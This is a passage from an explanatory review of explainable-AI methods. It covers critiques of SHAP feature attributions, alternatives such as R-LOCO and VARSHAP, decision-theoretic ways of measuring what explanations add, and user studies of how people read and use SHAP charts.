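$$v_x(S)=\operatorname{Var}\big[f(x_S,\,\tilde X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $\tilde X_{\bar S}$ is the randomly changed values of the features outside $S$. Learning an influential feature's value usually makes the output less variable. A feature's score is this reduction in variability, averaged over all orders in which the features can be learned, as in SHAP. For the patient in group A, the scores were about the same in both versions of the data.

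The repaired scores no longer show whether a feature pushes the prediction up or down, because variance falls either way. They also add up to the local variance instead of the prediction's distance from the average. In a linear model, the size of a feature's score is its squared coefficient times the variance of the random changes, which is the same for every case. An applicant with an average income and one with almost no income would therefore get the same score for income, so the local explanation of such a model adds nothing to a global one.

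There is also little evidence that VARSHAP describes models more accurately. On three datasets, its best versions had a slightly better average rank than Kernel SHAP across several measures (3.39 against 3.74, where lower is better). But Kernel SHAP came first on three of the measures of how accurately an explanation describes what the model does (faithfulness), and VARSHAP did better mainly on stability and brevity.

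*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) had earlier proposed a smaller fix, Neighbourhood SHAP, which keeps SHAP's calculation, including the signs, but takes the background data from near the case being explained.

### Credit for features that a prediction doesn't use

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, make a related objection that holds even when all features are independent and the computation is exact. They argue that a local explanation should give no credit to a feature that neither affects the output nor depends statistically on features that do. Their simplest example has six independent features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1:

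$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

The sixth feature is a switch. When it is negative, the model uses $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changing $x_3$ or $x_4$ has no effect on the prediction. But in half of the orders in which the features can be revealed, $x_3$ comes before the switch. There is then still an even chance that the model will use $x_3$, so learning its value changes the expected output by $x_3/2$. In the other half, learning it changes nothing. The SHAP value of $x_3$ is therefore $x_3/4$, and that of $x_4$ is $x_4/4$. The values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are only $\tfrac34x_1$ and $\tfrac34x_2$, and the switch gets the remainder.

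For some cases this puts the wrong feature first:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value | Role in this prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.2 | +0.15 | added |
| $x_2$ | 0.1 | +0.075 | added |
| $x_3$ | 0.9 | +0.225 | none |
| $x_4$ | −0.8 | −0.2 | none |
| $x_6$ | −0.5 | +0.05 | switch |

The SHAP values correctly add up to 0.3, the difference between the prediction of 0.3 and the base value of zero. But the two largest belong to features that have no effect in this case.

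The objection applies only to features that matter for other cases but not for this one. The fifth feature, which the model never uses, correctly gets a SHAP value of zero. Amoukou and Brunel prove that the problem can arise in any model that applies a different linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions.

Their alternative is R-LOCO, short for Regional Leave Out COvariates. It divides the input space into regions and applies a global method inside each one:

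1. For every case in the data and every feature, measure how much less accurate the prediction becomes without that feature. Each case now has a list of importance scores.
2. Group the cases with similar lists. In the example, cases with a negative switch score highly on $x_1$ and $x_2$ but close to zero on $x_3$ and $x_4$, and the others do the reverse.
3. Average each feature's scores within each group. Averaging over the whole dataset would give an ordinary global ranking, known as LOCO.
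4. Assign a new case to the group whose members are closest to it in the original features, and use that group's averages as its explanation.

If the groups match the regions, every case with a negative switch gets a score of ⅓ for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_6$ and zero for the rest, which removes the false credit. If some members of a group belong to another region, the false credit returns in proportion to their number.

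R-LOCO shows differences between regions that a single global ranking would hide. Its scores are averages over many cases, so analysts can apply standard statistical tests to them. But the averaging hides differences within a region. In the table, $x_1$ is twice as large as $x_2$, but both would score ⅓. The scores also have no sign and don't add up to the prediction. In effect, R-LOCO produces a small set of global explanations, one for each region, and each case gets the explanation for its region.

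The grouping can also fail, as in Amoukou and Brunel's example of a model that returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative. Their default score uses squared errors, which are the same on both sides of $x_1 = 0$, so the method can't find that boundary unless it also records the direction of each error.

In their test on the switch model, R-LOCO's top two features (excluding the switch) were the ones in use 97% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary LOCO and 41% for SHAP. SHAP's figure is surprisingly low, because ranking the exact values from the formula above by size should put the features in use in about 80% of the top two places. The flaw in the formula therefore can't explain most of the gap. On a more complicated model with interactions, R-LOCO's score fell to 67% and SHAP's was 44%.

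### Different variants and output scales

SHAP values for the same prediction also depend on which version of SHAP the analyst uses. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagine a removal company that uses a model to score job applicants from 0 to 1. Half of the applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are women who aren't. One possible model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who are good at lifting. The table shows the SHAP values for a man who is good at lifting, computed with conditional filling, marginal filling, and a uniform background in which every combination of features is equally common.

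| Filling | Men only: male | Men only: lifting | Men who lift: male | Men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

For the first model, conditional filling again credits a feature the model doesn't use. It gives lifting as much credit as sex, which could badly mislead someone checking for discrimination. The second model requires both features equally, but marginal filling gives lifting nine times as much credit as sex because nearly all the applicants are men, so being male does little to distinguish this one.

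Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal filling as the default for tree models, with a discussion of conditional values when the correlations are built into the data, for example when one column is computed from another.

The tree variant that uses counts of training cases instead of background data has a more serious problem, because its values can differ between trees that make identical predictions. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues construct two decision trees that make the same prediction for every input but split on their two features in a different order. The count-based method ranks a different feature first in each tree for at least 27% of cases. Marginal SHAP values are the same for both trees, since they depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024)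 describes another pair of equivalent trees, for which the count-based method gives one feature opposite signs.

These are constructed examples, and the variants often agree better in practice. In experiments on simulated data, *FADO* (2026) found that Kernel SHAP and both tree variants gave closely matching results overall, but this doesn't guarantee that they pick the same top feature for a particular person. Even one variant can give different answers when the analyst reruns it with a new random sample of background cases, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that the top feature sometimes changed. On a small diabetes dataset, conditional estimation made such changes less common but did not eliminate them.

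SHAP values depend on the output scale because SHAP averages the model's output, and averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whose log-odds could be 0 or 4 with equal chance, depending on the unknown features. The average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the two possible probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%.

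Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that the ranking of features can depend on which model output SHAP explains. Suppose a bank's model gives the log-odds of repayment as $x_1+x_2$, and the bank accepts anyone whose probability of repayment is above 50%. Both features average zero, but $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 2 among applicants and $x_2$ only 0.05. For an applicant with a value of 0.1 on both, each feature has a SHAP value of 0.1 in log-odds. If SHAP instead explains the decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject), $x_1$ gets about 0.48 and $x_2$ about 0.02. Someone who knows that $x_1$ is 0.1 can be nearly certain of acceptance, because $x_2$ is rarely below −0.1. Knowing only that $x_2$ is 0.1 barely helps predict the decision, because $x_1$ varies so much more.

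Kumar and Chandran also simulated a million applicants, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 and average log-odds of 1. The most important feature differed between log-odds and probability for 5.5% of applicants, and between log-odds and the decision for 10.8%. Disagreements about a feature's sign were about twice as common. When the features varied very little, log-odds and probability almost always agreed. They recommend explaining whichever output the bank uses, so a rejected applicant should get an explanation of the decision. The choice of output can also affect global explanations. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the order of features in the summary plot changes between log-odds and probability.

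### The defence that SHAP values answer a comparison

Defenders of SHAP can reply that many of these values are correct, but for a comparison that nobody specified. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature's SHAP value with marginal filling is the average, over all background cases $r$, of the share of $f(x)-f(r)$ that the Shapley formula assigns to that feature. They therefore advise users to choose the background deliberately.

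Their example is a high-income borrower rejected by a model trained on data from Lending Club, a US loan company. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28, against an average of 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a SHAP value of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, the values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first in both comparisons, but an applicant who saw only the first explanation would think the other three features had not affected the prediction.

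More generally, *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) asks researchers to say which specific question a new explanation method can answer.

A suitable background would fix several of the errors above. If the switch model's background contains only cases with a negative switch, the SHAP values are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$ for those two features and zero for all others. If the background for the loan applicant contains only people without large debts, irregular income gets zero instead of +5. Unlike R-LOCO, this approach keeps the signs and the differences between individuals. But the analyst has to know which region matters, and the switch and the debts no longer appear in the explanation, since all the cases being compared are alike in that respect.

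Choosing a group by its outcome is easier but less precise. As *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out, accepted applicants may be very unlike the person who was rejected. Any average over a background can also hide opposing effects, just as a global average can. For one prediction of hourly bike rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a SHAP value of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative effects mostly cancelled, yet it was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

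*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that SHAP simply measures something other than relevance. In the paper's formal sense, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. For the loan applicant, the missed payment and the absence of large debts guarantee a prediction of 40, so irregular income is irrelevant despite its SHAP value of +5. The paper questions whether any interpretation of such numbers could stop them from misleading decision-makers. That seems too strong when a reader wants a comparison with the average applicant, but it is more persuasive in the usual case, where someone sees a bar chart headed "why you were rejected".

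The defence also doesn't cover every failure. If two trees always make the same predictions, any question about what the model does should have the same answer for both. A method that ranks their features differently is therefore wrong, whichever question it was meant to answer.

### Whether inaccurate explanations reduce understanding

Errors in an explanation may make no practical difference to its readers. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 people recruited online in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). Participants saw a wavy line and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. The class depended on a peak or a dip in one short stretch of the line, but random peaks and dips of similar size made that stretch hard to find. A heatmap highlighted where to look but did not show which class was correct.

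The researchers generated the lines, the classes and the heatmaps themselves, so they could control how accurate the explanations were. Each participant saw heatmaps that overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they made 20 predictions without it. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
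|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, probably because it had little room left to fall. It is still unclear whether small errors matter. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

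Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants did little better than chance, though 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. At 70% and 55% accuracy, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate explanations seem mainly to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

The result may not carry over directly to SHAP. The heatmaps only imitated the output of such methods, and they erred by highlighting an area slightly to one side of the right place. SHAP makes different errors, such as crediting features that matter only for other people. Every participant was also given an explanation, so the study can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

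Participants weren't good at judging how much they had learned. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, participants did barely better than guessing, but 37% still agreed.

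## How to measure what an explanation adds for a given task

People are poor judges of how much an explanation taught them, so researchers usually set a task and count correct answers. The result depends heavily on the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 user studies of AI systems that help people analyse data or make decisions. The studies contradicted each other on basic points, such as whether experts follow recommendations too readily. Ziadeh and Knoche think one reason is that researchers describe their tasks too vaguely for anyone to tell which results should agree.

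### An explanation as information for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, take a more exact approach from decision theory. They value an explanation by how much it improves a decision, and they describe the decision by four things:

- the actions a person can choose between, such as approving or rejecting a loan
- the state, which is the fact the person doesn't know, such as whether the applicant will default
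- the payoff for each combination of action and state
- the information the person has before choosing, which can include the applicant's features, the model's prediction and an explanation.

The state can also be a fact about the model, such as its prediction for an applicant. The framework covers any case where a person uses an explanation to answer a question that has a right answer, but is unsure what that answer is.

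The next step is to work out how well an ideal reasoner could do. This imaginary person knows how often every combination of information and state occurs, updates their beliefs correctly, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If $V$ is the information they receive, $s$ the state, $a$ the action and $u$ the payoff, their average payoff is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big].$$

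An ideal reasoner with no information about the case knows only how common each state is, so they always choose the same action. Their average payoff is $R_\varnothing$, and no real person with the same information can do better on average.

One consequence is awkward for anyone who designs explanations. In Proposition 1, Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation $Z$ computed from the features $X$ and the prediction $\hat Y$ is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

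$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

The proof relies on the explanation being a fixed function of the features and the prediction. SHAP meets this condition because the model and the background data stay the same from case to case. An ideal reasoner could have worked out the explanation already, so seeing it can't change their beliefs about the state, or their choice. If the software samples coalitions at random, the SHAP values also contain some noise, but adding noise to an observation can't raise an ideal reasoner's expected payoff, by a theorem of David Blackwell's that *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) summarises.

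Nobody is an ideal reasoner, but the proposition is useful because it narrows down how an explanation could help someone. The person might lack some of the features, not know how the features relate to the state, or have all this information but be unable to work through it in the time available.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman model several kinds of people who might use an explanation. Someone who perceives the features only roughly may find a few importance scores easier to use than the raw data. Someone who forms the right beliefs but often picks the wrong action can check whether the highlighted features match their own view of the case, and rely on the prediction when they do. Someone who doesn't know how features, predictions and states are related would gain nothing from importance scores, and would need an explanation that gives direct information about the state, such as the probability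 that the prediction is correct.

People can learn from a global explanation how the features relate to the prediction. A global explanation is the same for every case, so it can't supply a feature value that someone is missing, but a local explanation sometimes can.

### Three measures of value

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values, which researchers can estimate at successive stages of a study.

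The theoretic value of explanation is $R_X-R_\varnothing$, the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from the features of each case. It is the same for every explanation, since no explanation can add information beyond the features. It serves to rule out unsuitable tasks. If always choosing the same action does almost as well as using the features perfectly, there is little for any explanation to improve.

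The human-complementary value is $R_X-R_D$, where $D$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation and $R_D$ is how well an ideal reasoner could do from those decisions alone. If people already use everything relevant in the features, $R_D$ equals $R_X$ and an explanation cannot add anything.

The behavioural value is the difference in average payoff between people who receive the explanation and people who don't, preferably measured in a randomised experiment. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people do worse without the explanation than they would by always choosing the same action, which suggests a badly designed task. A positive value doesn't prove that the content of the explanation helped. In one reanalysed study of fake hotel reviews, highlighting random words raised people's accuracy by 7 percentage points, while genuine highlights raised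 it by 10.

To compare explanations before anyone runs an experiment, they split the theoretic value in two:

$$R_X-R_\varnothing=(R_Z-R_\varnothing)+(R_X-R_Z)$$

An ideal reasoner could get the independent value, $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, from the explanation alone, but would need the features to get the contextual value, $R_X-R_Z$.

The medical example in the paper uses hospital records and chest X-rays from the public datasets MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR. A physician decides whether to order an invasive biopsy, which has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one always has a payoff of 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the payoff available without any information about the patient, so explanations could improve the decision somewhat.

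Guo, Ustun and Hullman compared four explanations of a model that predicts heart problems from the X-rays. Two were SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. The other two showed the physician a similar patient, either the nearest one with the same prediction or the nearest one with a different prediction. Both example-based explanations had a higher independent value than SHAP and LIME. But all four fell far short of 0.12, so a physician would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, and no explanation supplied much of it alone.

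This is only weak evidence against SHAP. No physician saw the explanations, and the "human" decisions came from applying fixed rules to radiologists' written reports. The explanations also concerned images, where a SHAP value belongs to part of a picture instead of a named feature such as age. The calculation also required grouping similar X-rays and explanations into clusters, because otherwise every X-ray would be unique and the ideal reasoner could get a perfect score by memorising each answer.

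### Local and global explanations in the lending model

The same framework can separate what a local explanation adds from what a global one adds. Guo, Ustun and Hullman don't make this comparison, so the following example is not theirs. It uses the lending model $f=20+20A+40BC$, where A is a missed payment, B an irregular income and C large debts.

Suppose a user knows this formula, and so already has a complete global explanation. Their screen shows A and B but not C, and they have to say whether the applicant's predicted risk exceeds 50. It exceeds 50 only when B and C are both "yes". If B is "no", the user knows the answer is no. If B is "yes", C is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so they are right half the time. Overall, they are right $\tfrac12\times100+\tfrac12\times50=75$ per cent of the time.

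| What the user sees, besides knowing the formula | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A and B | 75% |
| A, B and the SHAP value of A | 75% |
| A, B and the SHAP value of B | 100% |
| A, B and C | 100% |
| A, B, C and all the SHAP values | 100% |

When B is "yes", its SHAP value is +15 for applicants with large debts and +5 for the rest. A user who knows the formula can work out C from this value and answer correctly every time. A's SHAP value is +10 or −10 depending only on A, which the user can already see, so it adds no information. Someone who also sees C needs neither SHAP value, as Proposition 1 implies. With real models, this kind of inference is a privacy risk. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) and the review *SoK* (2026) describe how outsiders can use SHAP values to reconstruct features they were never meant to see.

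The size of the gain depends on the payoff. A user who sees nothing and always answers "no" is also right 75% of the time, so A and B add nothing if the payoff is the share of correct answers. Suppose instead that the user loses 3 points for missing a high-risk applicant and 1 point for a false alarm. Without information, they lose an average of 0.75 points per applicant, whether they always answer "yes" or always answer "no". Seeing B cuts the average loss to 0.25, because they can answer "yes" only when income is irregular. Seeing B's SHAP value as well reduces it to zero.

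The comparison changes if the user can see all three features but doesn't know the formula. Suppose they have only the average effect plots and estimate each prediction by adding up the averages, as in the earlier comparison of two models. Their estimates are right for seven of the eight types of applicant. The exception is applicants with an irregular income, large debts and no missed payment, whose risk the user estimates at 50 when the prediction is 60. A local explanation corrects this mistake because its values give the exact prediction. It adds something here only because the global explanation was incomplete. The formula would also correct the mistake, and would work for applicants whose predictions nobody has explained.

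People may also fail to use the information they have. Suppose the user who can't see C ignores the difference between +5 and +15 and answers "yes" whenever B's SHAP value is positive. They will still be right only 75% of the time, so the SHAP value's behavioural value is zero, even though it could have raised their accuracy by 25 points.

### Training an algorithm in the user's place

With a real model, nobody can list every case in a table like this. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, estimate the same kind of quantity by training an algorithm to do the user's task. Their method, SimEvals, has three steps:

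1. Build a large set of examples, each containing exactly what a user would see, together with the right answer.
2. Train a neural network on some of the examples to give the right answer.
3. Measure its accuracy on the others.

Researchers repeat this with different explanations, and without any, to see which ones contain information needed for the task. The table gives the algorithm's accuracy on three tasks. The first two rows show its accuracy with 1,000 training examples.

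| Task | Without an explanation | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output for a person in US census data | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Say whether the output would rise if one feature increased | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Detect a fault in the model's training data, from 1 case | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| Detect the same fault, from 10 cases | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| Detect the same fault, from 100 cases | 58.2% | 99.8% |

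The first task was easy with SHAP because the algorithm only had to learn to add up the values.

SHAP barely helped in the second task. Every example used a different model so that the algorithm couldn't memorise the shape of any one model. Each model's output had a peak or a trough along the feature being tested. A feature can have a positive SHAP value on either side of a peak, so the sign of the value doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. LIME estimates the slope near the case, which is what the task requires, and it raised accuracy to 99.7%.

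For the third task, Chen, Johnson and colleagues replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, to imitate careless handling of missing data. A single local explanation did little to help the algorithm detect this, but with a hundred it succeeded almost every time. Someone looking at a hundred local explanations is no longer really studying a single prediction. When the researchers gave the task to people, they showed them scatter plots of the SHAP values for 1,000 cases, one plot per feature. People did better with the explanations that had helped the algorithm, but they were right much less often than it was.

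Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that the information in an explanation doesn't by itself show how useful the explanation could be. In their example, a summary of a model's accuracy is the same for every case, so it carries no information about which answer is right for any of them. It could still improve decisions a lot by showing people that the model is unreliable and that they should rely more on their own knowledge.

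This objection matters especially when comparing local and global explanations. If all the examples come from one model, they all share the same global explanation, and the algorithm can't learn anything from it. The independent value $R_Z-R_\varnothing$ is also zero for any explanation that never changes. Ranking explanations in either way would make the formula for the lending model look worthless, even though a user who sees all three features needs nothing else. Chen, Johnson and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest varying the model from one example to the next, but they didn't test a global explanation on any question about a single case.

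The algorithm may also succeed with an explanation that is far too complicated for a person to use. A high score therefore only makes a local explanation worth testing on people, though a low score is a reason to doubt it.

Another approach is to build the explanation around what people are missing. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILIV-SHAP, which changes the quantity that SHAP divides among features to the payoff an ideal reasoner could gain by adding the model's prediction to people's own decisions. A feature that people already use well gets little credit, even if it moves the prediction a lot. In a test with 421 people who estimated house prices, highlighting features this way reduced errors more than ordinary SHAP values alone, at least when the model used information that people couldn't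 interpret.

### Language models as stand-in users

More recent work replaces the specially trained algorithm with a language model, which already has some of a person's background knowledge. However, the language model may be able to predict the output without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The researchers had chosen test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so its accuracy doesn't explain this agreement. Adding explanations made little difference for most of the language models, probably because they were mainly classifying the texts themselves.

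Replacing the class names with neutral labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues included a useless explanation that only gave the real name of the predicted class. It scored higher than every genuine concept-based explanation, because the language model could learn from it what the neutral labels meant. An explanation can therefore score high by giving away the answer, without revealing anything about how the classifier works. SHAP values could score high in the same way if the user only has to add them up to get the answer.

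Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley are more optimistic in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026). They compared results from 14 language models with those from five studies of people, each on a different use of explanations. The rank correlation between the models' results and people's averaged 0.65. It was highest for film recommendations (0.76) and lowest for people's willingness to act on advice about a rejected loan (0.51). Three of the studies compared only three conditions, so their rankings were coarse. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to shortlist explanations for testing on people, which seems about right given how much the correlation varied between tasks.

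### Four kinds of task

What a local explanation can add depends on whether the task concerns the explained case, new cases, the model's correctness, or changes to a case.

A test can ask about the explained case, such as which feature contributed most or whether the predicted risk is above some level. A local explanation has an obvious advantage on these questions, but it can make them too easy. If people see the base value and all the SHAP values but not the prediction, they can calculate it by adding those numbers, so a good score mostly reflects arithmetic.

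For new cases, people study some predictions with their explanations and then predict the model's output for other inputs. If those inputs come without explanations, people have to generalise, and a global explanation could help them as much as local ones. Researchers use the term forward simulation whether or not the test case has an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, defines it as predicting the output from an input and an explanation. Readers of such a study should check whether the test cases came with explanations, because a test case shown with its own SHAP values is an explained case, even if the person has never seen it before. The heatmaps in the experiment by Baer and colleagues avoided the most serious form of this problem because they did not reveal the class.

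When the task is to judge the model's correctness, people normally see the prediction and decide whether to trust it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation derived only from the model can help people predict its output, but can't help them judge whether a prediction is right unless they have relevant knowledge of their own. They imagine an alien who sorts news articles without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the association is sensible. A loan officer who knows that an applicant repaid their debts last week, however, has good reason to doubt a prediction if the SHAP value for debts is large. To judge whether the model as a whole is faulty, people may need many local explanations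 or a global display, as in the test with the altered ages.

Finally, a task can involve working out what the model would predict if something about the case were different. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* calls it counterfactual simulation to answer such what-if questions after seeing the original input, output and explanation. SHAP values may contain little of the information needed to answer them, as with the misleading +5 for irregular income. The lending model's formula gives the right answer to every such question.

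## Predicting what the model will do

In the lending model $f=20+20A+40BC$, the applicant with a missed payment, an irregular income and no large debts has SHAP values of +10, +5 and −15. A loan officer could use this explanation in three ways. They could read a fact from it, such as that the absence of large debts had the biggest effect. They could calculate the model's prediction for this applicant by adding the three values to the base value of 40. Or they could study the explanation, put it away, and try to predict the model's output for the next applicant.

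Predicting the model's output for the next applicant is much harder, because the officer must know how the model behaves beyond the explained case. Suppose the next applicant has an irregular income and large debts but no missed payment. The officer might keep the +5 for income and reverse the other two signs, since those two answers have changed. That gives $40-10+5+15=50$, but the model predicts 60, because irregular income has a SHAP value of +15 when debts are large. The first explanation doesn't show this.

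The same reasoning works in the additive model $g=10+20A+20B+20C$. The first applicant's SHAP values are +10, +10 and −10, so the guess for the next one is $40-10+10+10=50$, which is right. Local explanations therefore transfer most easily in models with few interactions. The global plots of these models also come closest to containing every local explanation already.

### Reading facts from an explanation

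Even reading a chart of SHAP values is harder than it looks. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 546 people who were recruited online and had at least a bachelor's degree. A model predicted Boston house prices from 12 features. Participants each saw two of three common types of SHAP chart, for two different houses, and answered nine questions about each chart.

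A bar chart shows each SHAP value as a separate bar starting from a common zero line. A waterfall plot lays the bars end to end, from the base value to the prediction. A force plot puts them in one horizontal strip, with positive and negative values pointing in opposite directions. The questions covered which features had the largest effects, whether a feature's effect was positive or negative, and the total effect of several features.

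The table converts the regression results from the first experiment, with 267 participants, into a typical participant's chance of a correct answer.

| Chart | Largest effects | Direction | Combined effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

The force plot was the worst of the three, mainly among people who saw it first. The waterfall plot is designed to show how the values add up, but it had no clear advantage over the bar chart, except perhaps for people who had already practised on another chart. In the second experiment, the researchers redrew the waterfall and force plots to remove some confusing design choices, but the changes made little difference. They tentatively recommend the bar chart because it is simpler.

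Scores for direction were low because participants gave definite answers to some questions that can't be answered from SHAP values. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% said that it would go up or down. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people fell back on common sense, for example that more crime must mean lower prices. People who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but got slightly fewer answers right.

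All three charts were local. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) also included global explanations. They trained small decision trees to predict which patients would develop coronary heart disease within ten years, and put the explanations into words for 49 people without medical or AI expertise. The local explanation gave the conditions that led to one patient's high-risk prediction. The global explanation listed every rule in the tree that leads to a high-risk prediction, then named the one that applied to this patient. Each had an easy version and a hard version, which used a larger tree. A fifth explanation listed the features with positive SHAP values for one patient, in order of size.

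After reading each explanation, participants ticked the features they thought were important to the model. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they now understood how the model would behave for another patient. In the table, the error is the share of features they wrongly ticked or left blank, and the rating runs from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Explanation | Error | "I understand how it would behave for another patient" |
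|---|---|---|
| SHAP list | 12% | 0.66 |
| Local rule, easy | 7% | 0.71 |
| Local rule, hard | 13% | 0.67 |
| Global rules, easy | 19% | 0.72 |
| Global rules, hard | 30% | 0.74 |

The errors don't show that people understand local explanations better, because the right answer changed with the explanation. After a local rule, the right answer was the few features in that rule, but after a global explanation it was every feature in the tree. The global task was longer and included several kinds of cholesterol that participants confused with one another. Everyone also saw the SHAP list first, before they had any practice.

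The ratings are more interesting because they concern new cases. They were slightly higher for the global explanations, but the differences were not significant. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers, 11 clearly preferred local explanations and 38 rated the global ones highest, though 22 of those 38 did so by only a small margin. Participants never had to predict the result for another patient, so it is unclear whether their confidence was justified.

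### Predicting with the explanation in view

People who are shown the SHAP explanation for a case may be able to predict the model's output just by adding, because the SHAP values and the base value sum to the prediction. They could do this even if the features had meaningless names, and a low score might only show that they didn't realise they should add. The task is a little harder if the display leaves out the smaller values, because users then have to guess their sum.

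Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, warned about this problem for explanations in general. They noted that LIME displays its own estimate of the model's output. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same cases that the explanations described. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people's predictions on another.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared Hase and Bansal's results with those of an algorithm trained to do a user's task. On census data, LIME raised people's accuracy from about 71% to 82%, and the algorithm's from 89% to 100%. However, the algorithm had the explanation of each case it was predicting, while the people predicting new cases did not. It probably reached 100% more because the explanations contained the answers than because it had learned anything about the model.

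Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested predictions with and without the explanation in one experiment. Their model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it predicted house prices in King County in the US. Participants saw four features: the number of bathrooms, living area, grade and age. Every explanation was a linear formula that multiplied each feature by a factor, then added up the results and a constant. There were four kinds:

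- The global explanation used the same formula for every house. It was a linear surrogate fitted to the model's predictions across the whole dataset.
- The two-region explanation had one formula for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones. A bathroom was worth about $16,000 in a smaller house and $57,000 in a larger one.
- The incremental explanation had the same two regions but presented the second formula as a set of changes to the first. Each thousand square feet added $95,000 in a smaller house, plus a further $120,000 in a larger one.
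- The local explanation came from LIME, which fitted a new formula around each house.

None of these explanations uses SHAP. LIME's factors are slopes that people have to multiply by a feature's value, whereas SHAP values only need to be added up. The two-region and incremental explanations are closer to R-LOCO, which also gives every case in a region the same explanation, but their formulas have positive and negative terms that add up to an estimated price.

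160 people passed a screening test, and another 336 failed it. Each person who passed saw only one kind of explanation. They worked through 30 houses, drawn from a pool with equal numbers of typical and atypical houses (2,500 square feet or more). For each house, they first saw only its features and estimated what the model would predict. Next, they saw the explanation, including the price its formula produced, and estimated again. Finally, they saw the model's actual prediction.

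| Average error | Global explanation | Other three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the explanation for this house | $270,100 | $172,600 |
| With the explanation in view | $145,100 | $66,000 |

The average house price was $589,800, so these are large errors, especially for the global group.

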